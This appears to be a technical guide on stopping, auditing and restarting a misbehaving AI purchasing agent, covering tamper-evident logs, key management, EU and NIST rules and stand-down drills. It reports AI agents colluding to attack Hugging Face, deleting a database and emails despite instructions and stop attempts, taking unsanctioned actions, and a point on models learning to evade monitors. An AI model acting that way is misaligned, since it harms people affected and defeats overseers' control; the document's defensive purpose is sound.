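Stopping an ordinary agent leaves more records than stopping one that holds its own key. The value of these records as evidence depends on who wrote them and whether anyone can still read and check them.

### What an auditor has to establish

Suppose the supplier refuses to take back the wrong parts, and an auditor has to find out whether the purchasing company acted properly.

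| What the auditor must establish | Record that can show it | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the stop | The order, tied to the officer's own login | The company's login server |
| On what grounds | The alert from 10:04 and the officer's stated reason | The monitor and the officer |
| When each enforcement point obeyed | Its receipt for the stop and its first refusal | Each gateway or service |
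| What the agent did before and after | Orders, payments and refused calls | The gateway, the suppliers and the payment service |
| What remained possible | A list of open tokens, sub-agents and queued work, and how each ended | The issuers and the services that held the work |

The claim "We stopped the agent at 10:06" is too vague to check against these records. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim about an agent has to name its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the company could claim that under the officer's stop order, no order from the purchasing agent took effect at any of its 12 suppliers between 10:06:35 and midnight, and name the suppliers' own order logs as the deciding records.

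The verdict is then "contradicted", "supported" or "undecidable". A single order from the agent at 10:20 contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. The auditor can return "supported" only with complete logs from all 12 suppliers. If one supplier lost its log for that day and no other record shows a late order, the verdict is "undecidable". Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate failure.

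A "stop" click recorded only in the harness's log is poor evidence that the officer ordered the stop. In a case Zhao constructed, an agent's chat interface recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no record of an approval. The confirmation showed only that something had happened in the interface under that user's account.

Differences between clocks can also mislead an auditor. Suppose a supplier's log shows an order at 10:06:38, three seconds after the gateway should have started refusing all orders. If the supplier's and gateway's clocks can differ by five seconds, the order may have gone through before or after that deadline. An identifier that appears in both logs lets the auditor find the order in the gateway's log and compare its time with the time of the stop, both recorded by the gateway's clock.

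The hardest thing to establish after a stop is what remained possible. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that one successful path is enough to establish an attack, whereas recovery has to cover every place where the harmful influence could become active again. It reviews 683 papers on agents that learn from experience and finds little evidence on whether repairs also reach the things an agent's saved state has influenced. The purchasing company would need evidence about every timer, token and reservation to prove that its stop worked, though a single late order would prove that it failed.

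### What each kind of stop leaves behind

| Method | What the record can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-based stop | The rule, the reason and each refused attempt | Calls that took another route, or later changes to the log by its operator |
| Revocation | A signed status with a date, and sometimes a reason | When each service began to refuse the credential |
| Expired lease | The end time, and the issuer's refusal to renew if it logs refusals | Whether somebody decided to stop the agent or the issuer was down |
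| Key destruction | A certificate or a witness's account of the erasure | That no copy of the key survives |

A policy-based stop can produce the most detailed record. If the gateway logs refused calls, the auditor can see that the agent tried to place 14 more orders after 10:06, what they were and which rule blocked them. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, three US agencies recommended keeping records of such attempts in voluntary practices published in October 2026. The log also has to include the supplier and the amount. Zhao notes that an IETF draft on agent identity lists seven minimum fields for audit records, which cover the requested action but not details such as its recipient.

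The operator of the gateway usually also runs the log, which weakens this record as evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that even an append-only log, which is meant to reveal changes to earlier entries, requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it. The operator may have an incentive to make its response look faster than it was.

A revocation creates a record at the issuer, which may be another company. For a certificate, this is a dated entry in the issuer's signed revocation list, which the auditor can check without trusting the purchasing company. But issuers can drop expired certificates from the list, so the purchasing company should save a copy. For a token, there is often less evidence, since an issuer that answers "active: false" gives neither a date nor a reason. In either case, the auditor needs receipts from the gateways to learn when the revocation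 took effect.

Destroying a key leaves the least evidence. A certificate of destruction can name the key, the device, the time and the people present, and a witness can confirm that the module reported success, but neither can rule out a copy on a forgotten backup. A new signature from the destroyed key would prove that a copy survived, but the lack of one would not prove that every copy is gone. The agent's failed attempts to sign never leave the company's machines, so the suppliers can't see them, and only the module or the harness can log them.

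### When destroying a key destroys evidence

If the officer erases every key connected with the purchasing agent at 10:06, the effect on the evidence depends on how the company protected its records.

**Encrypted logs** become unreadable if the erased key was the only one that could decrypt them. The company still has the files, but it can't show what the agent ordered or why the gateway refused.

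**Records authenticated with a shared secret** stay readable once the key is gone, but nobody can check them. Each record includes a code computed from its text and the secret key, and checking it requires recomputing the code with the same key. The approval decisions in Khan's SoundGate work this way, as do the audit receipts in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine. Even while the key exists, these codes are weak evidence in a dispute, because anyone who can check a code can also forge one.

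**Records with a public-key signature** survive best, since checking a signature doesn't require the private key. An auditor who examines one years later needs three things that the company must have kept:

1. The public key, to check that the signature fits the record.
2. The chain of certificates that ties this key to the gateway or person who signed.
3. A trusted timestamp, to show that the signature existed before the certificate expired or somebody stole the key.

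To get a timestamp, the company sends a fingerprint of the signed record (a short number computed from its content) to an outside service. The service returns a signed statement containing the fingerprint and the time, without seeing the record. Suppose the gateway signs its log at 10:07, and an intruder copies its signing key at 10:30. A timestamp from 10:08 shows that the log existed before the key was copied, so the auditor can still rely on it. Without a timestamp, the intruder could have written the whole log at 11:00 and dated it 10:07.

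The company should therefore never use the same keys for an agent and its logs.

| Key | Who should control it | What to do with it after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's signing key | The officer, through the hardware module | Suspend it, or erase it if necessary |
| Agent's memory key | The officer and the investigators together | Disable it, and don't destroy it before investigators have what they need |
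| Key that encrypts the logs | The audit team, in a separate module | Keep it as long as the logs |
| Key that signs the logs | The gateway or a separate logging service | Keep using it, so that later refusals are on record too |
| Secret for checking receipts | The audit team | Keep it as long as the receipts |

The officer shouldn't be able to erase the log keys, because the audit will also examine the officer's conduct. The harness shouldn't hold them either, so that an order to destroy everything that belongs to the agent leaves the evidence intact.

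### Logs that reveal tampering

An auditor with the right keys still needs to know whether somebody has changed the log. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the methods for detecting changes to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping, which introduced the hash chain. A hash function computes a fixed-length fingerprint from any data, and in practice nobody can find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous entry's fingerprint.

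In this example, a log has three entries, each represented by a number. To compute each toy fingerprint, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the entry's number and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. The last column shows what happens if somebody changes the second entry from 25 to 26.

| Entry | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer orders the stop | 12 | 12 | 12 |
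| Gateway refuses order 731 | 25 | 7 × 12 + 25 = 109, remainder 8 | 7 × 12 + 26 = 110, remainder 9 |
| Gateway refuses order 732 | 40 | 7 × 8 + 40 = 96 | 7 × 9 + 40 = 103, remainder 2 |

The change alters every later fingerprint, so an auditor who knows that the last one was 96 will notice it. But the company could recalculate the chain and present 2 as the correct value, or delete the third entry and end the log at 8. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the fingerprint that the company doesn't control, such as one held by a timestamping service. If the company sends out a copy every minute, it can rewrite at most the last minute of entries undetected.

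Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a further protection in 1998, for a log on a machine that an intruder may later take over. The machine starts with a secret key, and a trusted party keeps a copy of it:

1. The machine uses key 1 to compute a code for the first entry.
2. It computes key 2 as the fingerprint of key 1, and erases key 1.
3. It uses key 2 for the second entry, computes key 3 and erases key 2.

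An intruder who breaks in after the second entry finds only key 3. Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the original, so the intruder can't recover keys 1 and 2, which are needed to compute valid codes for changed versions of the first two entries. Destroying the used keys therefore protects those entries. The trusted party can still derive the other keys from key 1 and check the whole log. However, the intruder can forge everything from the third entry onwards, and if the trusted party loses key 1 too, nobody can check any of the codes.

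Checking one entry in a long hash chain means recalculating every later fingerprint. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With H for the hash function, the same three entries give:

a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3)

d = H(a, b)

root = H(d, c)

To prove that the gateway refused order 731, the company gives the auditor entry 2 with a and c. The auditor computes b from the entry, then d, then the root, and compares the result with a root that the company published earlier. The auditor doesn't have to see the other two entries. The company can also prove that it has only added to the log. The root was d when the log had two entries, so combining d with c must give the new root.

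The proofs stay short because each level of the tree halves the number of fingerprints. With 80 million entries, the auditor needs only about 27 fingerprints to check one entry. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design with 3 KB proofs for a log of that size, and notes that public logs of website certificates already use Merkle trees. For the purchasing company, a hash chain is probably enough. A Merkle tree becomes useful when a supplier wants proof of one refusal and the company doesn't want to reveal its other orders.

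All three methods protect only what has been written to the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for such logs, states that it doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

### Records that the agent's side doesn't write

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how serious this gap is by making a coding agent's harness falsify its own log in 28 runs. The harness left out a reply from the model in half the runs and added a sentence the model had never written in the other half. The log's hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs because the log was false from the start. A second log, kept outside the harness, revealed the falsification in every run.

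A log can be incomplete without any bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. It rejects any reply with more than one and records neither the calls nor the rejection. Logs from 19 of its 28 runs with one model lacked calls for this or a similar reason. An auditor relying on such logs would not learn that a stopped agent had attempted the missing calls. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a log an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

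Reading logs more carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations. When the researchers changed one detail in each of 115 logs, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals.

Comparing two logs worked far better. The outside log recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs the agent started and the files it changed. In 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm about invented text. The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in these runs matched the outside log exactly.

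Even the provider's copy can be wrong if the harness gives false information to the model as well. Dai and colleagues built a harness that reported failed software tests as passed. In all 11 runs where this happened, the log of model traffic contained the false result, and only the record of the test program itself showed that the tests had failed. The same problem can occur with an agent that places orders. If the harness reports a successful order to the model as failed, only the supplier's log shows that the order went through.

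These tests covered 14 short coding tasks on five harnesses and didn't involve stopping an agent. But Zhao proves a similar conclusion with the kind of argument that Liu and colleagues used for delivery receipts. A log that leaves out a forbidden order can be identical to a complete log from a run without that order, so nobody can soundly conclude from the log alone that the agent broke no rule. Signatures and hash chains don't change this. The proof assumes that outside records are accurate and that the company can't alter them.

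The systems that receive an agent's requests are the natural place to keep such records. The supplier needs order information to deliver, so its system logs orders regardless of what the purchasing agent's harness reports. An executive at the security company Mitiga makes this case in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. Mitiga sells services in this area, but the argument doesn't depend on its products.

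A receiving system's log must also identify the agent. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, the mail gateway's log records four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists three. Because a person may have used the same account, the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth. Giving each agent its own account would remove this ambiguity.

The other organisation may have deleted its log by the time anyone asks for it. TechRadar describes 90 days as a typical retention period. It also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one incident in 2026, and that Google took about four months to confirm another. With 90-day retention, an affected organisation would have had six days left to save its logs in the first case and none in the second.

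### Evidence gaps in NIST's workshop report

In November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621, which summarises a workshop on AI incidents held that May with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov lists several reasons why investigators may lack evidence:

- Ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and logins may miss changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent.
- An AI system can respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident.
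- The companies that supply the model, the cloud service or the programming interface may hold the records.

Recording events as they happen is especially important because incidents are hard to reproduce. The officer can't restart the purchasing agent the next day and expect it to order the same wrong parts. In slides for the workshop, Amazon Web Services (2026) warned, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist".

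SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* suggests six things to collect:

- the prompts and other context the agent received
- the tools it could use
- its actions and decisions
- its authority and delegations
- its output and what happened as a result
- its configuration

This is a sensible list, but it leaves out the stop itself. A company should add the stop order, the gateways' receipts and the refused calls.

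Contracts are the most practical way to secure records that other companies hold. Participants called for audit rights, duties to report incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. The purchasing company could require its model provider to keep copies of all calls for a year and hand them over on request. The purchasing company would have much less power to negotiate these terms after an incident.

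According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents and may update its general guidance on log management, but it has set no deadlines. The workshop report collects participants' opinions and doesn't measure how often evidence is missing.

### How long the EU requires logs to be kept

The EU's AI Act sets minimum requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that orders spare parts probably isn't in that category.

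| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their name | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |

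*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the logs to help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its operation. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must include the start and end of each use. It doesn't mention stop orders or refused actions, and Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Two technical standards on logging, one international and one European, were close to completion in September 2026.

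Flux Point Studios, which sells record-keeping software, explains that the six-month minimum in Article 19 applies unless other laws, notably data protection laws, require otherwise. The appliedAI Institute gives the same minimum for deployers.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

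Six months is longer than the 90 days that TechRadar calls typical, and would have been enough for both delayed notifications. But it may be too short for a lawsuit, so a company that stops an agent because of an incident should suspend routine deletion of its logs. Neither retention duty covers the supplier's order log, because the supplier doesn't provide or use the agent, so the purchasing company has to agree on a retention period with the supplier.

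Keeping logs can conflict with data protection. The purchasing agent's logs may include the names and phone numbers of suppliers' employees. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, these people can ask the company to erase their data, but the company can refuse in some cases, such as when it has a legal duty to keep the data. Participants in the NIST workshop saw the same conflict between keeping prompts and tool records for investigations and protecting the sensitive information in them.

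Deleting an entry would break the log's hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting each entry's contents and later clearing only those contents, which leaves the entry in its place in the chain. If the company encrypts each person's data with a separate key, it can also erase that data cryptographically by destroying the key. If the whole log used one key, destroying it to meet a single erasure request would make the contents of every entry unreadable.

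The chain must then use fingerprints of the encrypted contents. A fingerprint of an unencrypted phone number would reveal the number, since anyone could compute the fingerprints of all possible numbers and look for a match. The time of the entry and the officer's name may also be personal data, and clearing the contents doesn't remove them.

After the erasure, an auditor can still confirm that the gateway recorded something at 10:06:07 and that nobody has removed the entry. But if the supplier claims that the entry was an accepted order rather than a refusal, the auditor can no longer check the claim. The company can reduce this risk by storing the action, the amount and the gateway's decision separately from personal details, so it can erase a name without losing the proof that the gateway refused the order.

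## Saving state, restarting and the order of steps

Once its evidence is safe, the purchasing company will probably want to restart its agent. The difficulty depends on which stop the officer chose, what the company saved, and the order in which it acted.

### How far each stop can be undone

The table ranks six stops from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Stop | How to undo it | What else a restart needs |
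|---|---|---|
| Pause flag | Clear the flag | A check that the half-finished task still makes sense |
| Narrowed permission | Change the rule back | Removal of refused calls that are waiting for a retry |
| Suspended credential | Lift the hold | Time for every service to learn that the hold is over |
| Revoked credential | Impossible; the issuer has to grant a new one | A fresh approval, and safe delivery of the new credential to the harness |
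| Key awaiting deletion | Cancel the deletion before the waiting period ends | Somebody to enable the key again |
| Destroyed key | Impossible | For signing, a new key that the payment service accepts; for memory, a copy under another key or a fresh start |

The officer can cancel a memory key's deletion during the waiting period but can't restore a revoked token. The key still ranks lower because, if nobody cancels the deletion in time, the company loses the memory along with the key. The company can replace a revoked token in minutes at any time.

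An issuer can formally suspend a certificate. Under X.509, the standard certificate format, the issuer can give a reason for each entry on its revocation list, and "certificateHold" is the only reason that allows the certificate to become valid again. The issuer later either removes the entry or makes the revocation permanent. Industry rules forbid holds for public website certificates, so the purchasing company needs a private issuer to use holds.

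A hold has two drawbacks. Its end takes as long to reach servers as its start, so with a daily list the agent waits another 12 hours on average before a server accepts it again. And once the issuer has removed the entry, the current list contains no trace of the hold, so an auditor who checks an order signed during the hold would find a valid certificate unless the company saved the older lists.

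Reversible stops are valuable because an officer can use them on weak evidence. If the alarm is genuine with probability p, a stop prevents a loss D in that case, and the stop costs C either way, it is worth ordering when

p > C / D

Suppose stopping payments prevents a loss of €3,500 when an alarm is genuine. Suspending the signing key costs €100 in delayed orders, so it is worth doing if the alarm has more than a 2.9% chance of being genuine. If destroying the key costs €2,000, because the company has to create a new one and register it with the payment service, the officer would need to be more than 57% sure that the alarm is genuine.

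### Undoing what the agent did

Lifting a stop restores the agent's powers, but reversing the agent's effects is a separate job, and often a harder one.

| Effect | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Queued payment | Yes, if the payment service withdraws it before 10:40 |
| Wrong order, not yet shipped | Usually, by cancelling it |
| Wrong parts, already delivered | Only by compensation, such as a return for a partial refund |
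| Email that ended a supplier's contract | No; the company can only ask for a new contract |

Database engineers use the term "compensating transaction" for an action that offsets an earlier one. It rarely restores the exact starting point. If the agent placed seven wrong orders of €500 each and the supplier keeps 15% of the price of returned goods, the company loses €525 even if the supplier accepts every return.

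Compensation also requires authority that the officer has just revoked. A gateway that blocks every call that changes anything will also block cancellations. The company therefore needs a person, or a separate recovery program with its own credential, to cancel the orders. The agent shouldn't do this itself, because nobody yet knows why it went wrong.

Some losses can't be undone without a backup. America First Policy Institute, a US policy group, cites an agent at the start-up Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025 despite instructions not to. It also describes an agent that kept deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, despite repeated attempts to stop it, until she ran to her desktop and shut it down. Stopping the agent sooner would have saved more of her emails but wouldn't have restored those it had already deleted.

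### What to save

A restart needs some of the same material as an audit, plus everything that tells the company where the work stood.

| State | Why the company needs it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's working memory | Shows the current task, unsent requests and notes that the agent never wrote to disk | The process ends |
| Stored memory | Contains prices, past orders and possibly the cause of the fault | Somebody destroys its key, or a later run overwrites it |
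| Queues and open transactions | Show which orders are pending, accepted or half complete | They finish or expire |
| Model and prompt versions | Let investigators test the same combination | The provider retires the model, or a developer edits the prompt |
| Environment: software, settings, permissions, tool versions | Lets the company rebuild the agent, and compare it with what it approved | An automatic update replaces them |

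A company that rents its model can't save the model's weights, so it should record the exact version and ask the provider to keep that version available.

The saved copies must also be consistent with each other. Suppose the company copies the agent's memory at 10:03 and the list of orders at 10:05, while the agent is still working. An order from 10:04 is then on the list but missing from the memory. If the gateway blocks new effects before copying starts, the agent can't add orders through it while the copies are made.

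A copy of the agent's working memory probably includes live tokens and passwords, so anyone who can read it could act with the agent's authority. The company has to encrypt the copy and restrict access to it, and should still revoke the tokens it contains.

### What can go wrong when restoring it

The simplest danger is that a restored agent will repeat actions it took after the last save. If the harness saves its state every five minutes and places one order a minute, on average two or three orders will be missing from the saved state, and the agent will place them again. Before the restart, somebody has to compare the saved state with the suppliers' order logs. Keys that identify each action, like those in Khan's SoundGate, give further protection if the restored harness produces the same keys and the gate still has the old ones on record.

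The saved memory may also contain whatever caused the fault. If the agent ordered the wrong parts because of a false note from a supplier, the note will have the same effect after the restart. The company then needs a copy from before the note arrived, which may be long before the alarm. TechRadar reports, citing Anthropic, that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026, and that this went undetected for 72 days. After such a delay, a company that keeps daily copies for 30 days would have no clean copy left. It could check each note and keep only those with a known source, but for an agent that orders spare parts, starting with an empty memory and a fresh price list is probably cheaper.

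Restoring saved state can also restore old permissions. A copy of the harness's settings may include a refresh token that nobody revoked, or last month's wider spending limit. Saved approvals are just as risky, because an employee who approved an order at 9:50 didn't approve the same order for tomorrow. The worst mistake is to restore the wrong system, such as the issuer's database. Resetting it to a backup from 10:00 deletes the record that the issuer revoked the agent's tokens at 10:09, so the tokens may start working again.

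The new run should get new credentials and, in a system like Zhu and Wang's, a new version number for its root, so that services keep refusing anything left over from the old run. The new run could begin with read-only access and propose orders for a person to approve. The company can widen the run's permissions as it gains confidence.

If the company decides against a restart, it has to retire the agent properly. The Australian Government's technical standard for its own agencies requires them to shut down individual agents securely and to decommission or repurpose the computing resources dedicated to the system, including shared components.

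### An order of steps for the purchasing agent

The following order suits most incidents. The times are illustrative.

1. **Block effects (10:06).** The officer tells the gateway to refuse every call that changes anything, suspends the signing key in the hardware module and asks the payment service to withdraw the queued payment. The last wrong order passes the gateway no later than 10:06:35.
2. **Capture volatile state (10:07).** The officer disables the trigger that would start the backup agent after 60 seconds without a signal. Only then does the officer freeze the server and copy its working memory. Copying 64 gigabytes at one gigabyte per second takes about a minute.
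3. **Revoke credentials (10:09).** The officer saves the issuer's list of open tokens, revokes the refresh tokens and access tokens of the agent and its sub-agent, and puts the agent's certificate on hold.
4. **Close delegated work (from 10:12).** The team releases the reserved brake pads, deletes the weekly timer and removes the web address that triggers new orders.
5. **Verify (until the evidence is complete).** A colleague who did none of this work collects receipts from the gateways and checks the suppliers' logs, ideally with a proof of quiescence. The freight booking may stay unresolved.
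6. **Destroy keys (days or weeks later).** The company does this only if it still has a reason to, and only after somebody has opened the copied evidence on another machine.

Blocking comes first because it prevents the most damage and destroys nothing. Freezing the server first would be worse, since the sub-agent would keep running and any copies of the token would still work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents saw the same problem with isolating a single machine, because an agent can reach many tools and connected services.

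The reason to save state before revoking the token is weaker. A harness may crash or clear its session when its login fails, losing the current task. But if someone else is making two calls a second with a copy of the token, on a route that bypasses the gateway, waiting from 10:06 to 10:09 to revoke it allows 360 more calls. A company with two people on duty can avoid the choice by having one revoke the token while the other saves the state.

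Leaving key destruction until last matters mainly for decryption keys. If the company destroys the key to the agent's memory too early, investigators may be unable to explain the incident. Destroying the signing key early costs the company money but loses no evidence, because investigators can still check old signatures with the public key.

### When speed justifies another order

An officer who knows that an outsider has copied a credential should revoke it first, because a gateway inside the company doesn't control calls from outside. If the credential is a signing key, suspending the hardware module doesn't disable the copy, so the officer should first contact the payment service, which can refuse the matching public key. If an intruder is about to gain control of the module, the officer should erase the signing key at once, because the intruder could lift a suspension.

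It can also be right to end the process without saving anything. If an agent is deleting files that have no backup, and no gateway can block it, stopping it immediately matters more than keeping its working memory. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute terminated a set of test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Ending a test run does little harm because no customer is waiting for the result, but ending a working agent this way may leave transactions half-finished.

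Acting quickly can also lead an operator to stop too much. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations which can't establish how far an AI incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. In the purchasing company, this would mean stopping the maintenance agent as well. If the officer can't tell within a few minutes which agents have the same fault, pausing the others is reasonable because clearing a pause flag later is easy, but revoking all their credentials would be much harder to justify.

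### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary advice on handling such incidents: NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though it may also apply to companies that use such agents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

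The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They draw on NIST's general guidance for security incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which deals with attacks on a computer system. In what the agencies call a control incident, the AI system is itself the source of the problem. One or more agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review cites unauthorised financial transactions as one of the document's examples.

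Collecting evidence is practice 5 and shutting down is practice 6, but the numbering doesn't set an order. Both belong to the response stage, and the agencies want organisations to apply all ten practices throughout an incident. The operator therefore decides what to do first.

National Law Review summarises what the agencies recommend at each point:

| Task | Recommended measures |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | Automatically end the affected runs and pause similar agents; revoke every credential the agents accessed; remove anything that could restart the activity |
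| Preservation | Keep model weights, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), environments, logs and rejected tool calls, as far as the investigation needs them |
| Restart | Rebuild from verified copies; repair the weaknesses involved; test the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms; write down the decision and the remaining risk |

Beyond the steps above, the agencies call for revoking every credential that an agent accessed, which can be many more than the company gave it. They also call for shutdown policies that apply when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA. Without a working monitor, nobody would know if the agent started to misbehave.

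Before a restart, the operator should confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. For the purchasing agent, the company would send the recorded orders from 10:00 to 10:06 through the new gateway rules in a test environment and count how many get through. Replaying the recorded actions is better than running the model again, since the model might behave differently the second time. The replay covers only the mistakes that occurred, so the company also needs to test variations, such as orders for the same parts from another supplier.

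Recovery needs extra care during training, because the model is still learning. The agencies recommend procedures that neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Resuming a run could reinforce the behaviour if the model is still rewarded for the forbidden shortcut. Penalising only the misbehaviour that the monitor detected might teach the model to evade detection.

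*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on isolated test environments for AI models. The NSA and CISA had already co-authored the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on adopting AI agents, so National Law Review exaggerates when it calls the document the first government effort on the risks of such agents.

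In TechRadar's article, an executive at Mitiga objects that the document neglects the victims. Four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, but from his own tally he estimates that the number is probably over 80. He writes that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. He also points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the harness, the machine and the network, but leaves out the accounts and tokens through which a working agent acts. His criticism of the advice on detection is fair, although the advice on response does include revoking credentials.

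His third objection is to the definition. If a supplier's message tricked the purchasing agent into ordering the wrong parts, the agencies would count the orders as instructed, so the case wouldn't be a control incident. The officer should follow the same steps anyway, because nobody knows the cause at 10:06. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a two-part update of its general guidance. One part would cover security incidents and the other might cover misuse and malfunctions, which could close this gap.

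### How OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident

The largest stop that an AI company has publicly described came before these practices existed. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and began to contain them. A faster way to stop the agents could not have shortened the nine days between the start of the attack and the start of containment.

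The scale made a precise stop difficult. About 1,200 agents meant to work separately had been in contact with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to an investigation cited by Homeland Security News Wire. Without Control Room, OpenAI had to pause model inference for a whole class of research runs.

Further pauses followed in August:

- On 7 August, OpenAI said it had paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra wherever that work didn't meet strengthened controls.
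- On 18 August, it announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. The pause covered training that prepared its latest models for release.
- Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

All of these were pauses, which rank near the top for reversibility. Training can continue from a saved checkpoint, so a two-week pause delays training and leaves chips idle, but the model isn't lost.

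OpenAI required staff to pause an activity if an alert was still unresolved after 30 minutes. This rule relies on the same property, because it settles in advance what happens when people are unsure, which makes sense only if a mistaken pause does little harm. Applied to the purchasing agent, it would force a pause by 10:34, six minutes before the queued payment is due. At one order of up to €500 a minute, the agent could by then have placed 35 wrong orders worth up to €17,500, five times as much as in the timeline where the officer acts at 10:06. A 30-minute limit may suit a research laboratory, but it is too long for an agent that spends money.

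A written limit also helps only if people act on it when a real alert arrives. In the September incident described earlier, two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run.

The paused work on Astra could resume only once it met the strengthened controls. When OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September, it said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's confidence. The conditions in the October practices are more concrete, such as a successful replay and a written record of the remaining risk, but OpenAI had restarted its largest run seven weeks before the agencies published them.

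### Stand-down drills

A company can test in advance whether it can stop its agents. Homeland Security News Wire describes a stand-down drill, which tests whether an agent ordered to stand down can still access systems or is still acting. It argues that organisations should run the drill on agents working as a team, and withhold access to systems until they are sure the agents will obey.

The company should not rely on the agent to obey, though. If a cooperative agent halts when told to, the drill does not test whether the gateway would have stopped an uncooperative one. The company should repeat the drill, replacing the agent with a simple program that ignores the order and keeps sending harmless requests.

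In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a test for network operators that also suits other companies. An employee has a test agent make several simulated changes, including a pending notification to a supplier and a queued account update, and withdraws permission halfway through. Because Tsipursky doesn't accept a green light on a dashboard as proof, somebody then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

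For the purchasing agent, a drill with a test supplier could measure the following:

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Last effect after the stop order | The test supplier's own log | Any order more than 35 seconds after the order to stop |
| Coverage | Receipts and refused calls at every gateway | A gateway with neither |
| Delegated work | Timers and queue entries that the organisers hid beforehand | One that still runs |
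| False reassurance | The dashboard compared with the supplier's log | "Stopped" on the screen while orders arrive |
| Evidence | A timeline that an outsider builds from the saved records | A gap that nobody can explain |
| Restart | Orders after the restoration | A duplicate |

The organisers should order the stop at the worst moment, just after the harness has renewed its token, and record the longest delay as well as the average. They should sometimes give no warning. The security training company SANS suggests asking whether an alert on a Saturday would reach anyone within the hour.

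Another of its questions is how long it would take to replace every credential, and when the organisation last did so. Replacing 480 keys at three minutes each would take a company 24 hours. Knowing this before an incident may persuade the company to automate the replacement or give its agents fewer keys.

Eurasia Review adds that operators should show they can continue essential work without the AI. If nobody at the purchasing company remembers how to order brake pads by hand, the officer will hesitate to stop the agent, which lengthens the stop delay.

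A few successful drills prove less than they seem to. If a stop fails with probability q, and drills are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

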